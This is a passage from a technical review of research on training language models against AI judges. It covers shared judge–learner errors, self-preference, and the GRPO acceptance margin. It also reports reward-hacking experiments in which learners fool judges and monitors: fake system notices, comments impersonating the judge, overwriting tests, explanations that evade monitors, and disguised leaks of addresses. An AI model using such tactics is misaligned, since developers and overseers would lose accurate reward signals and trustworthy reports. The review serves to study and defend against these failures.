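Similarity also limits what a learner gains from another model's labels. Goel and colleagues had four small models label data for 15 language tasks and trained three larger models on those labels. The larger models' average accuracy rose 7.4 points from 75.1%, but they gained less on tasks where they resembled their supervisor. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy. Labels that repeat a learner's mistakes can't correct them. The learners didn't copy every error, though. When the supervisor got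 an item wrong but a learner trained on the true answers got it right, the learner trained on the supervisor's labels also got it right 71.9% of the time.

Goel and colleagues studied 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. They compared each model only with others of similar accuracy from different developers, so a shared developer doesn't explain the trend, and harder questions raised similarity only slightly. They caution that these results are correlations. To establish a cause, researchers would have to make a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable, and nobody has a good method for that yet.

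### Self-preference and real quality

A judge and the text it scores are most alike when the judge wrote the text. Panickssery and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models acting as judges favour their own text. A judge may prefer its own answers because they are better, so later studies have tried to separate self-preference from quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts an independent estimate of an answer's quality from the judge's score.

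*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that capable models' preference for their own answers was often justified. But stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to choose their own answer when it was wrong and the alternative was right. Longer reasoning before the verdict reduced this tendency. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) similarly found that DeepSeek-V3 was a more accurate judge than Llama-4-Scout overall, but a less accurate one when its own answer was wrong.

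Such comparisons may exaggerate self-preference. A question that the judge answered wrongly is probably hard for it, so it might choose a wrong answer no matter who wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore measures how much more often the judge favours its own poor answers than equally poor answers from a model of similar ability. This distinction matters less to developers who train against a judge, because a judge that shares the learner's mistake passes the violation whether it favours familiar text or can't recognise the mistake. It does matter when they choose a remedy, since hiding the author's identity can only help with favouritism.

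Controls have also shrunk measured self-preference in newer models. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), GPT-5.5's raw scores were 0.86 points higher for its own answers than for other models' answers, while Grok 4.3's were 0.67 points lower. The apparent self-preference disappeared in a controlled comparison.

The evidence seems stronger for a smaller preference that judges have for their own model family, at least among older open models. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families compare pairs of answers from all four. They measured the preference by comparing different judges' support for the same family, because how much more a judge supported its own family than the others mostly reflected which family was best (a correlation of 0.95). The Yi judge, for example, gave Yi's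 answers 49.7% support, compared with 42.1% from the other judges. Judges from all four families favored their own, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Controlling for human verdicts hardly changed the estimate, although the two human labelers agreed with each other only moderately.

Familiarity may explain part of this preference. On average, judges gave tokens in their own family's answers about twice the probability they gave tokens in other families' answers. When Awuni and colleagues added this difference to their regression, the same-family coefficient fell by 61%, though they don't claim that familiarity causes the preference.

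### Training data from the judge's relatives

A learner can also come to resemble its judge through training data. Developers often have a strong model write example answers, train a smaller model to imitate them, and then use the same strong model or a closely related one as the judge. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges favour models trained on data from models related to the judge. The bias was stronger for smaller learners and particularly hard to detect on subjective questions. Many questions about harm are subjective, so the bias may also be hard to notice in safety training.

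Suppose a large model writes thousands of sample conversations for the furniture shop's assistant, and some of the helpful replies give map coordinates for a customer's home. The assistant learns to do the same. If the large model then acts as judge, it is likely to approve replies that contain coordinates, even if the assistant comes from a different company and has a different architecture. Developers couldn't detect this problem from the two models' names, so they would need to know where the training data came from, including data that somebody else used to train the base model.

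### Measurements on safety labels

Models that share factual errors may not share errors about forbidden outputs. There is less direct evidence on safety errors than on factual ones, and most of it measures something slightly different from the correlation in the joint-failure formula.

In the largest study, which covered learners but no judges, Chang and colleagues trained 150 small models and compared which of 3,212 jailbreak prompts got past each model's refusals. They varied the pretraining data and the random seeds used in pretraining and in later safety training.

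| What two models share | Correlation between the prompts that break them |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining data, different runs | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Some jailbreaks work on almost any model, which explains much of the agreement between unrelated models. But two models built from the same pretrained model were jailbroken by nearly the same prompts. Replacing the safety data used in fine-tuning barely changed the gap between the first two rows. If models share errors in judging as they do in refusing, a judge fine-tuned from the learner's own base model is a poor choice, and even one from a separate pretraining run on the same data would be better. But Chang and colleagues didn't test judges, and nearly all their models had the same safety training.

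Other studies test whether judges are lenient with models from their own family. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) analysed 7,489 verdicts by Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 on replies to prompts involving risks to children. After adjusting for each judge's strictness and each model's failure rate, the odds that a judge called a reply unacceptable were about 30% lower when the reply came from a model in its own family. A judge that would otherwise flag 20% of its family's replies would flag about 15%. This leniency hardly changed the ranking of the models. The regression doesn't include human labels, so the lenient verdicts could have been right.

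In *aipsy-judge*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) had three models score their own and each other's replies in mental-health, companion and coaching conversations from 0 to 5. The Gemini judge scored its own replies 0.99 points higher than the other two judges did, while the GPT and Claude judges scored their own about 0.12 points lower than the others did. These figures don't allow for a judge's general strictness. The published averages imply that the Gemini judge also scored the other models' replies about 0.56 points higher than the other judges did, which leaves roughly 0.4 points of self-preference. They also imply that the Claude judge scored other models' replies about 0.9 points lower than the other judges did, so it may have been the most lenient towards itself relative to its usual standard.

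Evidence against a family effect is weaker. *MHSafeEval* (2026) compared labels from GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found no sign that family mattered. The two judges agreed on 60% of GPT-3.5's replies and 62% of Gemini 2.5's. With this much disagreement, a modest bias could easily go unnoticed, and the agreement rate can't be used to tell which judge was lenient.

*Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) comes closest to measuring shared misses. Human labels showed that a safety judge had confidently passed ten harmful replies. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both caught the same one and missed the other nine. GPT-4o-mini caught none, and the specialised classifier Qwen3Guard caught two. Where the original judge had been unsure, GPT-5.6 Sol caught eight of nine harmful replies and wrongly flagged about a quarter of the harmless ones. Sending only uncertain cases to a stronger judge to save money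 would therefore have left all ten confident misses uncorrected.

With a sample of only ten replies, catching one is compatible with a true catch rate as high as about 45%. The study's two human annotators also disagreed on 29 labels, so some of the ten may not be clear violations. The overlap is still striking, because two frontier models from different companies passed the same nine replies.

### Judges from another family

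Using a judge from another model family should remove the preference that Awuni and colleagues and Krishna-Kumar and colleagues measured, but it may do less to reduce errors that capable models share. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two replies and compared their choices with reference labels from RewardBench, a standard test. The frontier judges were three Gemini models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

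| Pair of judges | Average error correlation |
|---|---|
| Two Gemini models | 0.40 |
| Two frontier models from different providers | 0.42 |
| A frontier model and a small open-weight model | 0.07 |

Changing the provider made no difference on average. GPT, Claude and Grok had an even higher correlation of 0.56 with each other, and 0.60 on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset that covers safety and helpfulness. These correlations are between judges, but a frontier learner might share errors with a frontier judge in the same way.

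Open-weight models were wrong on about 34% of pairs, compared with 11% for the frontier models, which limits their value as judges even though their errors have a low correlation with those of frontier models. With these averages, the joint-failure formula gives a rough estimate of how a second judge would do on the pairs that a frontier model gets wrong. Another frontier model would repeat about 48% of those errors, and an open-weight model about 43%. The open-weight model would also reject about a third of the frontier model's correct choices, compared with 6% for the other frontier model.

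As in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, wrong reference labels could account for some of this correlation. If 4% of the labels were wrong and each frontier judge otherwise erred independently 4% of the time, the frontier judges' apparent errors would correlate at about 0.46 with each other and about 0.1 with those of an open-weight judge, close to what Hossain and colleagues found. They tested random label errors and saw little change, but only for the open-weight judges, which are less sensitive to them. The same doubt applies to the finding that capable models make more similar mistakes. Label errors probably aren't the whole explanation, since *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used labels from 100 people per item and still found that nine judges from seven families provided only as much information as about 2.2 independent votes.

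In one clinical safety study, two judges from different model families disagreed mostly because one was stricter. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) compared GPT-5.4-nano with Claude Sonnet 5 on 3,534 replies. GPT-5.4-nano rated 1,147 replies unsafe that Claude rated safe, and the reverse happened only 15 times. Their unsafe rates differed by 54 percentage points on Gemini 3.5 Flash's replies and by under 5 points on Grok 4.3's. Without human labels, nobody can tell which judge was more accurate, and a developer who switched judges might mistake the new threshold for a change in the learner.

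Developers can test candidate judges on their own learner's violations instead of relying on model family. People would first find the violations in a random sample of the learner's replies, and each judge would then label them. If one judge misses 30 of 60 violations and another misses 12, the second is better at catching this learner's violations, even if the first scores higher on a public benchmark. Developers would also have to compare the judges' false alarms. The main obstacle is human labor, because when 1% of replies are violations, people have to read about 6,000 replies to find 60.

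## Experiments that train a learner against a judge

A judge's miss rate on the learner's current violations can change once training starts, because the verdicts change what the learner produces. Researchers have to run the training to measure this change. They have mostly used mathematics, where they can count how many of the accepted answers are right by checking them against a separate answer key. They call exploiting the judge "reward hacking" or "judge hacking", and they call misses "false positives".

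### From verdicts to updates

Most of these experiments use *group-normalised* reinforcement learning, usually a method called GRPO. The learner produces a group of replies to each prompt, often eight, and the judge gives each reply a reward of 1 (accepted) or 0 (rejected). The algorithm then compares each reply with its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reply's reward, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes replies with a positive *advantage* $A_i$ more likely and the others less likely.

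A passed reply gets the largest advantage when the judge flags nearly all the others. If the furniture shop's assistant gives eight replies to the courier with a torn label and the judge passes two, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passed reply gets an advantage of 1.73 and each flagged one gets −0.58. If the judge passes six, each passed reply gets only 0.58. If it passes all eight or none, every advantage is zero and the learner learns nothing from the prompt.

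### The acceptance margin

Let the learner's replies fall into kinds, such as refusals, plain leaks and leaks that follow an apology. Kind $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of the replies, and the judge accepts it at a rate $a_i$. The average acceptance rate is $q = \sum_j p_j a_j$. In a simplified learner with one adjustable weight $\theta_i$ for each kind, the average update is

$$\Delta\theta_i \;\propto\; p_i\,\frac{a_i - q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

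A kind of reply gains weight only if the judge accepts it more often than the average reply. With one good kind $g$ and one bad kind $b$, the differences from the average are $a_g - q = p_b(a_g - a_b)$ and $a_b - q = -p_g(a_g - a_b)$. So

$$\Delta\theta_g - \Delta\theta_b \;\propto\; p_g\,p_b\,\frac{a_g - a_b}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

Training favours the good replies only if the judge accepts them more often than the bad ones, that is, if $a_g > a_b$. The difference $a_g - a_b$ is the *acceptance margin*. It equals the judge's specificity minus its miss rate, so even a poor judge can have a positive margin. A judge that misses 40% of leaks and wrongly flags 20% of proper replies has a margin of $0.8 - 0.4 = 0.4$.

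In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derive this condition for GRPO. In their mathematical model, bad replies die out if the margin is positive and take over if it is negative. A smaller positive margin only slows learning, so training with a judge whose margin is 0.5 takes about twice as many steps as training with a perfect one. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to write Python programs and added random errors to the rewards, accuracy rose if the margin was positive and fell if it was negative, as predicted.

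That conclusion depends on an assumption that all bad replies have the same acceptance rate. Suppose the shop's judge accepts 90% of proper replies, 5% of plain leaks and 97% of leaks that follow an apology. Under a closely related update rule, which Rad and colleagues also analyse, the shares after training of total strength $s$ are

$$p_i(s) \;\propto\; p_i(0)\,e^{s\,a_i}$$

| Training strength $s$ | Proper replies | Plain leaks | Leaks after an apology | Judge accepts |
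|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 49% | 1% | 48% |
| 5 | 96% | 1% | 3% | 89% |
| 20 | 92% | 0% | 8% | 91% |
| 50 | 60% | 0% | 40% | 93% |
| 100 | 4% | 0% | 96% | 97% |

At the start, the judge misses only 7% of leaks, and the average margin is 0.83. Training first cuts leaks from 50% of replies to 4%. Apologetic leaks then slowly replace the proper replies, because the judge accepts them slightly more often. The acceptance rate rises throughout, so the judge's verdicts never show that leaks are increasing again. For training to keep leaks down, the margin has to be positive against each kind of bad reply the learner can produce.

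Penalizing the learner for drifting from the original model would help here. The formula has the same form as the one for the attacker model with a KL penalty, and a penalty of $\beta = 0.2$ would hold the learner at $s = 5$. But developers can't tell which penalty is right if they don't know the true leak rate.

### Random errors and patterned errors

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) also assumes a positive margin and errors that depend only on whether the answer is right. It estimates one pair of error rates from a small labelled sample and uses them to correct all the rewards. On programming problems, this raised one small model's accuracy from 9.0% to 10.5% and another's from 8.6% to 8.7%. The correction treats every accepted reply alike, so the apologetic leaks would keep their advantage.

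Experiments broadly support the distinction between random and patterned errors. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the structure of a judge's errors matters more than their rate. In one experiment they describe, researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions at random, and Qwen2.5-7B's score on a mathematics test still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without errors. However, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped at random, even though the margin was still 0.4.

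*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested the effect of patterned checker errors in arithmetic tasks. According to Gupta and Joshi, the learner's final accuracy was 0.6% when the checker accepted any wrong answer containing the word "python", compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When the checker accepted such answers 80% of the time, learning was much slower but didn't fully collapse. At 50%, the learner no longer exploited the pattern.

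The collapse happened even though correct answers also passed every time and the margin was zero, not negative. A learner can't choose to be correct. It can only attempt the problem, and an honest attempt passes only when it succeeds, which is rare on hard problems. The pattern therefore passes more often than honest attempts on those problems.

The mistakes real checkers make don't always cause this much damage. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied a published set of program tests that accepts some wrong programs. Gupta and Joshi report that the leaky tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points while accuracy on new problems stayed about the same. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), by contrast, training on 320 responses raised acceptance from 69.5% to 99.4% and lowered correctness from 30.5% to 2.2%. More than half of that learner's accepted answers were already wrong when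 training began. How often a learner produces a pattern at the start may therefore matter as much as how often the judge accepts it.

### Exposure

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested this directly. They define a pattern's *exposure* as

$$\text{exposure} = \text{propensity} \times \text{acceptance rate}$$

where propensity is the share of the starting learner's replies that show the pattern. They multiply the result by 256, the number of replies in a training step, to get the expected number of rewarded uses per step. The factor $p_i$ in the update formula gives a reason to expect exposure to matter, because a rare pattern earns few rewards even if the judge always accepts it.

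Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems with whole-number answers, using judges that compared the model's answer with the correct one. Before training, they measured how often each judge accepted each of 14 patterns on 471 problems. The patterns contained no solution and included a lone "{", the words "Thought process:", fake system notices and bare claims that the answer was correct.

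The model almost never produced these patterns on its own (19 times in 174,760 replies), so the researchers *seeded* them. They took 2,000 of the model's own correct answers, replaced about a quarter with examples of the patterns, and fine-tuned the model on the resulting set. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the set. The researchers rotated these shares across three versions of the learner, so that a judge would see learners with different propensities for the same pattern.

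Of the 36 main runs, which used seven judges, 12 ended in exploitation. In all 12, the first pattern the learner exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern also had the highest acceptance rate in 6 of these runs and the highest propensity in 2, but in 5 it ranked highest on neither measure. Three runs with an unseeded learner showed no exploitation.

In six further runs, Lyu and colleagues seeded only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose three pairs of patterns so that exposure pointed to one pattern in each pair and either acceptance or propensity pointed to the other. Each pair had two runs, and the table shows the first.

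| Pair | Pattern | Propensity | Acceptance | Exposure | Exploited first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claim that "advanced algorithms" confirm the answer | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | yes |
| 1 | Claim that theorems prove the answer | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | no |
| 2 | Lone "{" | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | yes |
| 2 | "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | no |
| 3 | Claim that theorems prove the answer | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | yes |
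| 3 | Fake system notice | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | no |

The pattern with the higher exposure came first in all six runs, within the range of training steps that the researchers had recorded in advance.

Exposure doesn't predict what happens afterwards. In three of the four runs with the first two pairs, the other pattern later took over. The update formula explains why this can happen. As the first pattern fills the groups, the average acceptance rate $q$ approaches that pattern's own rate, so only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can still gain. In the fourth run, such a pattern existed, but the learner had already stopped producing it.

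The seeding limits what can be concluded from the experiment about ordinary training. In the main runs, the learner exploited no pattern with an exposure below 1.92, and the unseeded model's exposure would have been below 0.03 even with a judge that accepted everything. Acceptance alone also separated exploited patterns from the others fairly well, with an area under the curve of 0.937 in the main group of 24 runs, compared with 0.974 for exposure. Exposure had a larger advantage over acceptance in identifying which pattern was exploited first.

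With longer training, the learner may exploit rarer patterns. Exploitation began after the first pattern had earned between 234 and 804 rewards, so the delay was roughly inversely proportional to exposure. If that relation held well beyond the data, a pattern with a tenth of the lowest exposure that led to exploitation would start to be exploited after about 1,500 steps, five times the length of these runs.

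### Hard prompts and a more accurate judge

The learner exploited the judge only on hard problems, which the original model had solved once or twice in eight tries. In 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the set of problems, the learner exploited the judge on hard problems in seven pairs and on easy problems in none.

The vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of replies to hard problems early in training, so an accepted pattern had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems they accepted about 65%, and the advantage was 0.7 to 0.8. A pattern that passes 40% of the time is therefore well above average on the hard problems but below average on the easy ones. The two sets of problems came from partly different sources, which could have contributed to the difference.

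Lyu and colleagues also compared two judges, an existing model and a version of it that other researchers had fine-tuned. The fine-tuned judge judged 97.9% of the learner's ordinary answers correctly, and the original 93.3%. But the fine-tuned judge accepted a lone "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. The learner exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs on hard problems, and the original in only one run. As in the static tests of near-empty answers, accuracy on ordinary answers didn't reveal the weakness.

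### Wrong answers that read well

A learner can exploit a judge without using a strange string. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school word problems, without seeding any patterns. The judges received the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. The reward depended on how strongly they favoured "Yes" over "No" when asked whether the final answer was right.

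The table compares accuracy on 200 new problems before training and after 150 steps. It also gives the share of those answers that the training judge accepted.

| Source of the reward | Learner | Accuracy | Accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5B | 33% to 9% | 68% to 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5B | 33% to 25% | 57% to 91% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5B | 33% to 33% | 47% to 58% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.5B | 61% to 59% | 69% to 90% |
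| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 61% to 61% | 66% to 78% |
| Answer key | 0.5B | 33% to 32% | not applicable |
| Answer key | 1.5B | 61% to 65% | not applicable |

In one typical exploit, the 1.5-billion-parameter learner correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31, and the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the answer.

Training with the answer key as the reward raised the bigger learner's accuracy by 5.4 percentage points on a larger set of 500 problems, so the same training could work when the rewards were right. The smaller learner gained only 2.2 points, which could be chance, so Wang can't attribute its lack of improvement to the judge. But training against the weaker judges clearly made that learner worse.

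Accuracy during training was also misleading. It rose in 11 of the 12 combinations of learner and judge, but the accuracy of the learner's most likely answers to new problems hardly changed. In the four combinations that Wang checked, training had mostly made the learner's random samples closer to the answer that was already most likely.

### The judge's quality or the capability gap

Wang measured the depth of exploitation by how many of the initially rejected kinds of wrong answer the judge later accepted. Across the 12 combinations, depth correlated at −0.69 with the judge's initial ability to separate right from wrong answers (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Larger judges were exploited less deeply within each model family, but size predicted depth poorly between families. Depth was 0.37 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, 0.67 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama and 0.85 for a 7-billion-parameter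 OLMo.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) hold in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that exploitation gets worse precisely when the judge is weaker than the learner. If this gap is what matters, developers have to improve the judge every time the learner improves, whereas they could keep using the same good judge if only its own quality mattered.

Kenton and colleagues used a Gemini 2.5 Flash model as the learner and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge, on competition-style mathematics. The learner started out slightly less accurate than the judge on the problems but soon passed it. When they weakened the judge by disabling its hidden reasoning and limiting its visible answer to fewer than 50 words, the learner exploited it sooner. This change both lowered the judge's quality and widened the gap between judge and learner, so either could explain the earlier exploitation.

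Wang compared combinations of judge and learner for which the two explanations predict different results. A judge with 3 billion parameters is 6.3 times the size of the small learner, and a judge with 7 billion is 4.9 times the size of the larger one. The first judge also had the bigger lead when Wang measured capability by performance instead of size. If the gap determined how soon a learner exploits its judge, the small learner should have taken at least as long as the larger one, but it exploited its judge 3.5 times sooner. A second pair of combinations gave a result in the same direction.

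This is evidence against the gap as the only cause, but nearly all of Wang's judges were larger than their learners, and Kenton and colleagues wrote about the opposite case. The one smaller judge solved 58.5% of the problems, close to the learner's 61%, and came from another model family. Over all 12 combinations, the correlation of depth with the gap was −0.30. The 95% interval for the difference between the two correlations runs from −0.95 to zero, so Wang can't separate the explanations statistically. A clearer test would train a series of learners against the same judge, some much weaker and some much stronger. Wang's comparisons of two learner sizes under the same judge gave mixed results.

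### Rubrics and features that the judge favours

Outside mathematics, judges often score replies against a rubric, and a learner may raise its score through a feature unrelated to quality. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately rewarded such features. A clean judge scored each reply, and a second judge added half a point if the reply had a chosen feature. The features were certain words, a fixed format, blessing phrases and self-praise. The learner, Qwen3-4B, trained on general instructions or on health questions.

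Six of the eight combinations of feature and dataset led to exploitation, in which the total reward kept rising while the clean score stalled or fell. Exploitation began between steps 68 and 478, and tended to begin earlier when the feature had occurred mostly in good replies at the start of training. Ordinary learning then made the feature more common before the learner began to exploit it, so an initially rare feature may become common before exploitation starts. The researchers suggest that in the other two combinations, the feature was too unusual for the learner to find in time.

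The original model scored 42.8 on the health benchmark, compared with 47.4 after clean training and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus. Some of the exploiting learners lost almost nothing on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark graded by a language model. One trained on general instructions with the self-praise bonus scored 10.5, while its cleanly trained counterpart scored 8.5. The experiment shows how exploitation develops, but not how often natural biases lead to it, because the injected bonus was large and the same for every reply with the feature.

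### Judges that reason before the verdict

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compared judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that don't. The open model gpt-oss-120b served as the reference standard and supplied the labels for training smaller judges. Learners easily exploited the small judges that didn't reason. Learners trained against the reasoning judges scored well with gpt-oss-120b, which seems to be what developers want.

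Many of those high scores came from outputs that deceived the judges. The same outputs also did well on Arena-Hard by deceiving other models. A second judge kept out of training can therefore share the weakness and confirm a false improvement. In this experiment, reasoning seems to have removed the easy exploits and left harder ones that worked on more judges.

Kenton and colleagues' standard judge also reasoned, but the learner still exploited it by inserting comments that impersonated the judge. These comments appeared in about 90% of the learner's outputs 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

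### Debate

Kenton and colleagues' main remedy was to give the judge an opposing view. One copy of the learner solves the problem, and another argues that the solution is wrong. The judge reads both and votes eight times. The solver receives the share $r$ of votes that go to the solution, and the critic receives $1 - r$. Both roles train the same model. The critic can point out an error that the judge would otherwise repeat in all eight votes.

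| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with debate | 74.7% |
| Answer key as the reward | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key, though it needed more steps to reach its peak. Kenton and colleagues put more weight on what happened after the peak. Accuracy fell without the critic as the reward kept rising, but held through much more training when the critic was present. That is valuable where there is no answer key, because developers then can't see when to stop.

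The critic can exploit the judge too. In early experiments without a word limit, its critiques grew long and it won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, though it also stops the critic from explaining subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think exploitation of the judge is probably the default outcome of debate training without such limits. With the weakened judge, the critic often invented quotations or errors. Letting the solver reply in this setting kept the judge more reliable and raised accuracy almost to the level of the ordinary judge with debate.

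Some simpler changes failed. The solver exploited the judge faster when the judge saw two solutions side by side than when it saw one, and solutions written in numbered steps peaked at lower accuracy. A critic that didn't train along with the solver did no better than the judge alone.

### Patches, stronger judges and penalties

Developers who find an exploited pattern can block it with a rule. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with one pattern blocked in each. In two runs they blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, but the learner had originally exploited a different pattern and did so again. In the other two they blocked the pattern that the learner had exploited first, and another took its place only 10 or 20 steps later. Exposure identified the first exploited pattern in three of the four runs and acceptance alone in none, so exposure is the better way to choose which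 patterns to block if developers can block only a few.

In the same study, switching to another type of judge helped more. The small verifier xVerify, which outputs only "Correct" or "Incorrect", accepted each of the 14 patterns on at most 0.4% of problems, and no learner exploited it. Gupta and Joshi similarly report that judges trained only to classify answers resist these patterns better than judges that write out an assessment. Neither finding covers fluent wrong solutions like the one about the children's pictures.

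*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) studied penalties during training. In the main test, a programming task, the learner, Qwen3-4B, could get full marks by overwriting the tests. A monitor looked for this and took away reward from solutions it flagged. The monitor was either a language model or a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the learner's internal activations. In most runs, the learner still ended up exploiting the loophole. Under the language-model monitor, 29% of cheating solutions included an explanation after the code, compared with 5% without a monitor, and the monitor missed cheating more often when such an explanation was present.

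Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors whose errors were random. At 70% or 90% accuracy, these did at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, as one would expect from the acceptance-margin condition. With a simulated monitor that was right 90% of the time, cheating earned 0.8 points on average and an honest attempt about 1.25, and the learner could not improve its odds because the errors had no pattern. A real monitor's errors follow patterns that the learner can exploit, so its accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it would do during training.

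More capable language models lost less accuracy during training. Adding reasoning helped one model and hurt another. Frequent or heavy penalties suppressed cheating but also taught the learner to evade more. Mixing in easier problems reduced cheating with and without a monitor, in line with Lyu and colleagues' result on hard prompts. Wong and colleagues applied these lessons to a medical chat, where the learner could earn reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, and to biographies, where it could earn reward by inventing facts. Some redesigned interventions returned exploitation to its rate before training.

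### From mathematics to forbidden outputs

The experiments on exposure and on judge quality trained learners of at most 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems for at most 300 steps. They also left out the KL penalty, which may have made exploitation easier. The medical and rubric experiments used somewhat larger learners and included a KL penalty, and those learners also exploited their rewards. Exploitation is therefore likely to occur when judges look for forbidden outputs too, but thresholds such as an exposure of 1.92 will probably be different.

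The acceptance-margin condition doesn't depend on the subject, but developers have an advantage when they teach a model what is forbidden. A learner can nearly always refuse a forbidden request, whereas it often can't solve a hard problem, and most judges pass a refusal. Disguised leaks therefore become more common during training only if they pass even more often than refusals do.

This protection weakens once developers also reward helpfulness, which they must do to make the assistant useful. Suppose the shop gives one point for passing the safety judge and one for doing what the customer asked. If a courier insists on an address, a refusal earns about 1 point. The reply "the blue house opposite the post office" earns 1.2 points on average even if the safety judge misses it only 20% of the time. An offer to pass on a message might satisfy both judges and earn more, but the learner has to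 find that answer first.

Successful attacks may have the same effect as hard problems. If seven of eight replies to an attack leak openly and the judge flags all seven but misses a disguised leak in the eighth, the eighth reply has an advantage of about 2.6. A training loop that concentrates on its most successful attacks would produce many such groups. None of these experiments tested this, but it would be a reason to mix in attacks that the learner already resists most of the time.

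Developers could also estimate exposure before safety training. Suppose 2% of the assistant's replies to attacks give landmarks in place of an address and the judge misses 60% of those, while 0.2% hide the street in a poem and the judge misses them all. The exposures are 1.2% and 0.2% of replies, so the landmarks are more urgent. In mathematics, an answer key and a list of known patterns made exposure easy to measure. For forbidden outputs, people would have to read replies that the judge passed and identify the kinds of leak themselves. A kind that doesn't appear in 4,000 replies could still make up as much as 0.075% of them.

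## Complete loops in research and in developers' practice

Most of the experiments so far changed one part of the loop and held the others fixed. Studies of complete loops run all the parts together, and a model usually grades the result too. A lower attack success rate at the end can therefore mean either that the learner has improved or that the final grader misses its remaining violations.

### Repairing the judge before the learner

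In *ARES*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a loop to find requests on which the learner and its judge both fail. The loop has two judges. A *reward model* scores replies during training, and a separate language model, the grader, decides whether a reply was harmful. The learner was Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model.

The attacker model builds each request from a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic. In one example from the paper, a digital forensics expert asks for detailed steps to make a deepfake video, supposedly for a courtroom demonstration. For each request, the attacker model also writes one harmful reply and one safe reply. The learner then answers the request, and the grader scores its answer from 0 (complete refusal) to 5 (extreme harm). The reward model scores the two prepared replies, which tests it even when the learner refuses. The results determine what needs repair:

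| | Reward model scores harm low | Reward model scores harm high |
|---|---|---|
| **Learner refuses** | Nothing to repair | Repair the reward model |
| **Learner complies** | Train the learner | Repair both |

The bottom right cell is the joint failure that shared errors produce, and training then rewards the violation.

The search concentrates on these cases. After a successful attack, the system raises the weight $w$ of each component it used, such as the persona:

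$$w' = \min\left(w\left(1 + 0.2\,\frac{s_{\text{judge}}}{5} + 0.2\,\min\left(\frac{s_{\text{rm}}}{40},\,1\right)\right),\; 0.15\right)$$

Here $s_{\text{judge}}$ is the grader's harm score and $s_{\text{rm}}$ is the reward model's score. A persona's weight rises from 0.05 to 0.06 if the grader gives 5 and the reward model gives 0, and to 0.07 if the reward model gives 40. The cap of 0.15 keeps one successful persona from dominating the search.

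Liang and colleagues collected 4,000 samples and repaired the reward model first, because its rewards are used to train the learner. They mixed in general data to preserve the learner's abilities, along with harmless requests that models tend to refuse. The comparison model went through the same two-stage repair, but with 10,800 examples from a general safety dataset.

| | Before safety training | General safety data | ARES |
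|---|---|---|---|
| Safe on StrongREJECT | 79% | 94% | 97% |
| Safe on HarmBench | 75% | 88% | 95% |
| Safe on PKU-SafeRLHF | 74% | 82% | 96% |
| Harmless requests wrongly refused | 7% | 9% | 10% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 80% | 77% | 82% |
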